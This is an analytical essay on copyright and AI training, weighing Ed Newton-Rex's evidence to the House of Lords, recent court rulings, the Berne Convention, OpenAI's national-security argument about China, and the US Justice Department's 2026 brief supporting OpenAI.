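When Newton-Rex appeared before the Communications and Digital Committee in December 2025, he complained that people with vested interests were saying US courts had already declared training legal. He was right that the courts hadn't settled the question. But he described the Anthropic case only by its $1.5 billion settlement over pirate libraries, and left out Alsup's finding that the training itself was fair use. Peers who hadn't read the ruling could easily have thought Anthropic had lost on training. He may just have been summarising quickly, since he also left out the 2025 ruling against Ross, which was then the best American decision for his side.

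Newton-Rex was more accurate about the Meta ruling. He said Judge Chhabria had given future plaintiffs a "roadmap", which is fair, because the opinion explains at length how they might win. He also quoted the judge as saying it was very hard to see how training models to compete with the people they learned from could "ever" be fair use. Chhabria wrote something close to this, but he was describing tools that could significantly harm the market for the books, and plaintiffs still have to prove that harm.

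Newton-Rex also told the committee that ministers were wrong to call British copyright law uncertain. He is probably right about commercial training inside the UK, since no exception clearly covers it, but no British court has ruled on the point. Getty Images, the photo agency, sued Stability AI in London and then dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that Stability had trained there. Newton-Rex explained this to the peers and added that Stability would "almost certainly have lost".

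He didn't mention that Getty's other main copyright claim had failed a month earlier. Getty had argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the UK. The High Court disagreed because the model doesn't store copies of the images. On that reasoning, a company can train such a model abroad and offer it to British users without infringing copyright in this way. Newton-Rex also told the committee that copyright lawyers in Britain and America disagree about whether training is legal, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that there is no uncertainty.

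A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model's weights contained copies of the lyrics, and that both these copies and the outputs infringed copyright. Newton-Rex said OpenAI had lost "for training on song lyrics that were then regurgitated". This is slightly imprecise, because the court accepted that Germany's text and data mining exception can cover copying to prepare and analyse training data, but found that it doesn't cover lasting copies inside a model. The ruling is therefore a setback for developers whose models memorise training data, but has much less bearing on other models.

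### The Berne Convention

Newton-Rex also argued that the opt-out exception, which the British government was still considering, would break the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The treaty allows an exception to the reproduction right only if it passes three tests: it must be limited to certain special cases, not conflict with normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. He thought it "pretty clear" that letting a company train a competitor on someone's work fails the last test, and cited the barrister Nicholas Caddick KC, who had concluded that the government's plan might well breach the treaty.

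This is plausible but less clear than he suggested. Whether the prejudice is unreasonable may depend on how well an opt-out works or whether authors get paid. Japan adopted an exception that can cover commercial training in 2018, and the EU adopted one in 2019. No international tribunal has ruled against either.

His argument might have been stronger if he had relied on the requirement that an exception be limited to special cases. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel applied essentially the same three tests to an American law that let bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying. The panel found a breach, partly because most bars and restaurants qualified for the exemption. An exception for every commercial AI developer might fail for a similar reason. The US paid $3.3 million in compensation for the first three years and never changed the law.

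## Does competition with China justify an exemption?

In March 2025 OpenAI also warned about the consequences of losing in court. Lehane called fair use for AI a matter of national security. He warned in his letter that if Chinese developers have "unfettered access to data" and American companies don't have fair use, the race for AI "is effectively over".

In its letter, OpenAI complains that the US doesn't clearly protect AI training by statute, but it doesn't quite ask for a new exemption. It asks the government to open up more of its own data, find out whether other countries restrict American companies' access to data, and stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright rules on those companies. It also wants the government to monitor lawsuits and weigh in where "pro-innovation principles" are at risk. If all this worked, OpenAI would be free to train without permission,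 as it would be under an exemption.

OpenAI objected to opt-outs in foreign rules, saying that the EU's made access to data less predictable and that Britain's planned exception would create the same barriers. Fifteen months earlier, it had offered its own opt-outs to the House of Lords as evidence that it supported creators. A company can consistently favour voluntary opt-outs and oppose compulsory ones, but it then decides how well its own opt-outs work.

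Axios' *AI firms push to use copyrighted content freely* (2025) reported that both companies had presented the use of copyrighted material as a matter of national security. This description fits OpenAI better than Google. Google mentioned a "global AI competition" elsewhere in its submission, but its paragraph on copyright doesn't mention China. It is about avoiding long negotiations with data holders, and its example is access to scientific papers.

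### The China argument, step by step

OpenAI's argument seems to be:

1. Chinese developers will train on everything they can get, including copyrighted material, whatever other countries' laws say.
2. If American courts reject fair use, American companies will lose access to that material.
3. Access to that material decides who leads in AI.
4. So if American courts reject fair use, America loses the race.

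More than 400 entertainers signed an open letter against the companies' requests in March 2025, but the press doesn't seem to have reported any response from Newton-Rex to either submission that month. His nearest statements are a talk he gave to publishers in Washington by early April and his evidence to the Lords that December.

The claim about Chinese developers is the strongest part of the argument. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, Sag has little doubt that China would change its law almost instantly, and probably retrospectively, if the Communist Party thought copyright was holding back AI. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to respect intellectual property, but an American company would be unwise to count on that. Newton-Rex pointed out to the Communications and Digital Committee that China has signed the Berne Convention, and he wanted Britain to lead international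 discussions on copyright. That might help eventually, but it is little guide to what Chinese labs will do in the meantime.

It's much less clear that American companies would lose access to the material, because they could still buy licences if fair use didn't apply. In Washington, Newton-Rex accepted that licensing "inflicts some kind of extra burden on AI companies", but said they would end up with equally capable models, Publishers Weekly reported. Nobody has tested this with a leading model. Still, companies would lose only the material whose owners refuse or can't be found. They could also train in Japan or Singapore, which have broad exceptions for this kind of copying. The US government presumably wouldn't like that, but it would be better than losing to China.

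The claim that this material decides the race is the hardest to assess. OpenAI's letter lists copyright as only one of four Chinese advantages. The others are the Chinese government's ability to marshal energy, talent and money, its influence over countries where it builds infrastructure, and the burden that American state laws place on American companies. OpenAI's main evidence that the US lead was narrowing was R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. But American labs had been training on unlicensed material all along, and this hadn't kept them far ahead.

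The two submissions allow a crude estimate of how far losing data would set a lab back. OpenAI wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each halving of resources lowers intelligence by the same amount. Google wrote that the computing power needed for training has historically doubled every six months. If data and computing power were interchangeable, losing half the data would set a lab back about six months, and losing nine tenths would set it back about 20 months. These numbers are only illustrative, because data and computing power aren't interchangeable and some data is much more useful than the rest. But a lab might recover from a six-month delay, while a 20-month delay could decide a close race. OpenAI didn't estimate how much useful data it would lose.

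Newton-Rex told the Lords that Britain's lack of big AI companies had "nothing to do with copyright law", since Google, Facebook and Twitter had also developed elsewhere, before generative AI. This is a reasonable answer to British ministers who hoped a new exception would attract such companies. But copyright could still affect competition between two countries that already have leading labs.

He also complained that Peter Kyle, Britain's former technology secretary, had gone on podcasts to say that copyright law was uncertain and had to change if Britain was to compete with China. Newton-Rex thought such remarks discouraged licensing, because companies put off buying licences if they think the government will soon make them unnecessary. Making the China argument can therefore discourage licensing even if the argument is correct.

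Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before anyone had heard of it. The argument's convenience for these companies is a good reason to check it carefully, but doesn't make it wrong.

### Who should pay for a national need

Even if OpenAI is right on every point, that wouldn't settle who should pay for the material. In the same letter, OpenAI asked for tax credits and government guarantees to help finance data centres. It expected taxpayers to share that cost, but wanted the owners of training data to bear the cost of the data. Newton-Rex had long complained that AI companies expect free data, and in Washington he said they spend up to $1 million on an engineer and $1 billion on a model.

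Congress has already provided for some cases in which the government needs copyrighted work. Under section 1498, the US federal government can authorise a contractor to use the work on its behalf, and the owner can then claim reasonable compensation from the government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a brief supporting OpenAI against the New York Times, states in a footnote that the government isn't claiming to have authorised OpenAI's copying in this way.

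However, that doesn't deal with the cost to companies that aren't working for the government. China won't follow American copyright rulings, according to an article in Just Security. Even if Newton-Rex is right that licensed models would be just as capable, they would cost more to build, and Chinese labs would pay nothing extra. Licensing a collection the size of Books3 at HarperCollins's price could double the cost of a billion-dollar model. Chinese labs also release many models for anyone to download, so American businesses could easily switch to them.

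I think this is the best version of the China argument, but it supports a weaker conclusion than OpenAI's. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, calls the copyright lawsuits an "existential threat" to leading American labs. But Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one of them and kept releasing leading models. Higher costs are a reason to keep licences cheap, or perhaps to subsidise them.

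### Small developers and long negotiations

The Justice Department also argues that only the largest technology companies could afford licence fees, so a ruling against fair use would let a few of them control the market. Copyright law has sometimes protected newcomers. According to another Lawfare article, the Supreme Court refused to let copyright stop cable television from competing with broadcasters. But Congress later made cable systems pay royalties under a licence set by statute, and cable kept growing.

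Copyhype, a copyright blog, replies that AI engineers, chip makers and power companies all charge for what they supply, and nobody calls that a threat to competition. Newton-Rex argued in Washington that unlicensed training itself hurts newcomers, because it leads websites to shut AI companies out. He cited a study of 14,000 of the top websites used for training, in which the share with restrictions rose from 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Fees that rise with revenue would protect small developers more precisely than a rule that also lets Google train for free.

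Google's complaint about negotiations concerns time as much as money. Developers often can't tell whether a dataset is useful until they have trained a model on it, so they would have to agree on a price before either side knew what the material was worth.

Newton-Rex dismissed this kind of complaint. He told the Lords that AI companies that don't know how to license "should hire some people who have worked in licensing before". At Stability, a consultant took only half a day to list the music datasets the company could probably license. But listing datasets doesn't secure the licenses, and music has large owners who can each license many works at once. Google's concern about delay is reasonable, especially for early experiments. That seems a better reason to let researchers experiment first and pay if they release a product than to exempt companies from ever paying.

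In a later policy paper, which Search Engine Journal summarises, Google compared AI training to an art student taking inspiration from a gallery. Newton-Rex had already rejected such comparisons in Washington. Artists accept that other artists will learn from them, he said, but a company that scrapes as much work as it can is building "a highly scalable competitor".

### Does science need novels and pop songs?

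Newton-Rex also denied that AI's benefits to science depend on training on creative work. In Washington he cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which learned from protein structures. He said no major scientific discovery had come from a model trained on people's music or writing. The Trichordist, a musicians' rights blog, took the headline of its post *You don't need to train on novels and pop songs* from an undated remark in which he made the same point.

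AlphaFold is a good example for him because Google cites its creators' Nobel Prize in the submission. But in the paragraph on copyright, Google asks for access to scientific papers, many of which are under publishers' copyright, and an argument about novels and pop songs doesn't address that request.

His claim about discoveries is also out of date. The Justice Department's brief cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in 2026, and it was a general model, not one built for geometry. It's hard to know how much novels or news articles contributed to that result. Training on them might help a model follow a long argument, or nearly all the benefit might come from mathematics papers and code.

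The Trichordist blog (not Newton-Rex) argues that Google's new model for cancer research learned from scientific data and not from novels or lyrics. The blog seems to mean C2S-Scale, which Google and Yale announced in October 2025. Google made it by taking Gemma, a general language model trained on a huge number of web pages, and training it further on biological data. General models therefore do contribute to science and are hard to keep separate from scientific ones. Newton-Rex's position then depends on whether licensed and open text could train equally good general models.

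### What Washington did

The Constitution gives Congress the power to write copyright law, and courts decide whether a particular use is fair. A president can propose legislation, raise copyright in trade talks, and have the Justice Department tell a court what the government thinks. But a president can't use a plan to change the fair-use statute or require a judge to rule for OpenAI.

The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 didn't address copyright, but Trump did in a speech the same day. He said AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from, called the idea "not doable", and added that China wasn't doing it. He also wanted to spare the companies complicated contract negotiations, an argument Google had also made.

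That October, an organisation backed by large technology companies urged the Justice Department to intervene in the copyright cases, according to Schliep (2025) in *Tech-Backed Group Wants DOJ's Help In AI Copyright Cases*. Pedigo (2025), in *Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for big tech*, says the Chamber of Progress, a Google-backed group, asked the administration to ensure that all AI training counts as fair use. Pedigo, who works for a publishers' trade body, strongly opposed the request.

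In legislative recommendations sent to Congress in March 2026, the administration stated that training on copyrighted material doesn't violate copyright law. It also encouraged Congress to consider systems for rights holders to license their work collectively, but suggested that the legislation shouldn't say when a licence is required. Such systems would make it easier for rights holders to bargain together, but wouldn't give a developer who can rely on fair use any reason to bargain with them.

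The Justice Department filed its brief on 1 September 2026, apparently the government's first intervention in the AI training cases. The brief has only advisory weight, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). In it, the department treats training separately from a model's later output and asks the court to reject any argument that training language models on copyrighted text is illegal. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, thinks the brief is mostly right on the law. The Copyright Office had been much more doubtful about commercial training the year before. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the filing surprised key agencies.

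On China, the Justice Department argues in its brief that rules that make it significantly harder to build AI in the US threaten national security and help foreign adversaries. According to Waldvogel (2026), in *DOJ urges judge to rule for OpenAI, Microsoft in N.Y. Times lawsuit*, Stanley Woodward, one of the officials behind the brief, wrote on social media that the administration would never let the country fall behind its adversaries because of a "plainly incorrect understanding of copyright law".

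But in a footnote to the brief, the department is more cautious than OpenAI had been. It takes no position on whether licensing would be financially or logistically feasible. It says paid licensing would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage, whether or not it would be an existential threat to the American industry. This is far easier to defend than the claim that the race would be over, but it justifies less. Patents also put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals that ignore them, and the US still enforces patents. A court can consider the public benefits of AI when it weighs the fair-use factors, but the statute doesn't mention foreign competition.

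Fischer (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Democratic lawmakers demanded in November 2026 to know whether any outside companies had influenced the department's position. OpenAI had publicly asked the government to weigh in on such lawsuits 18 months before the brief, but that doesn't show that its request prompted the filing.
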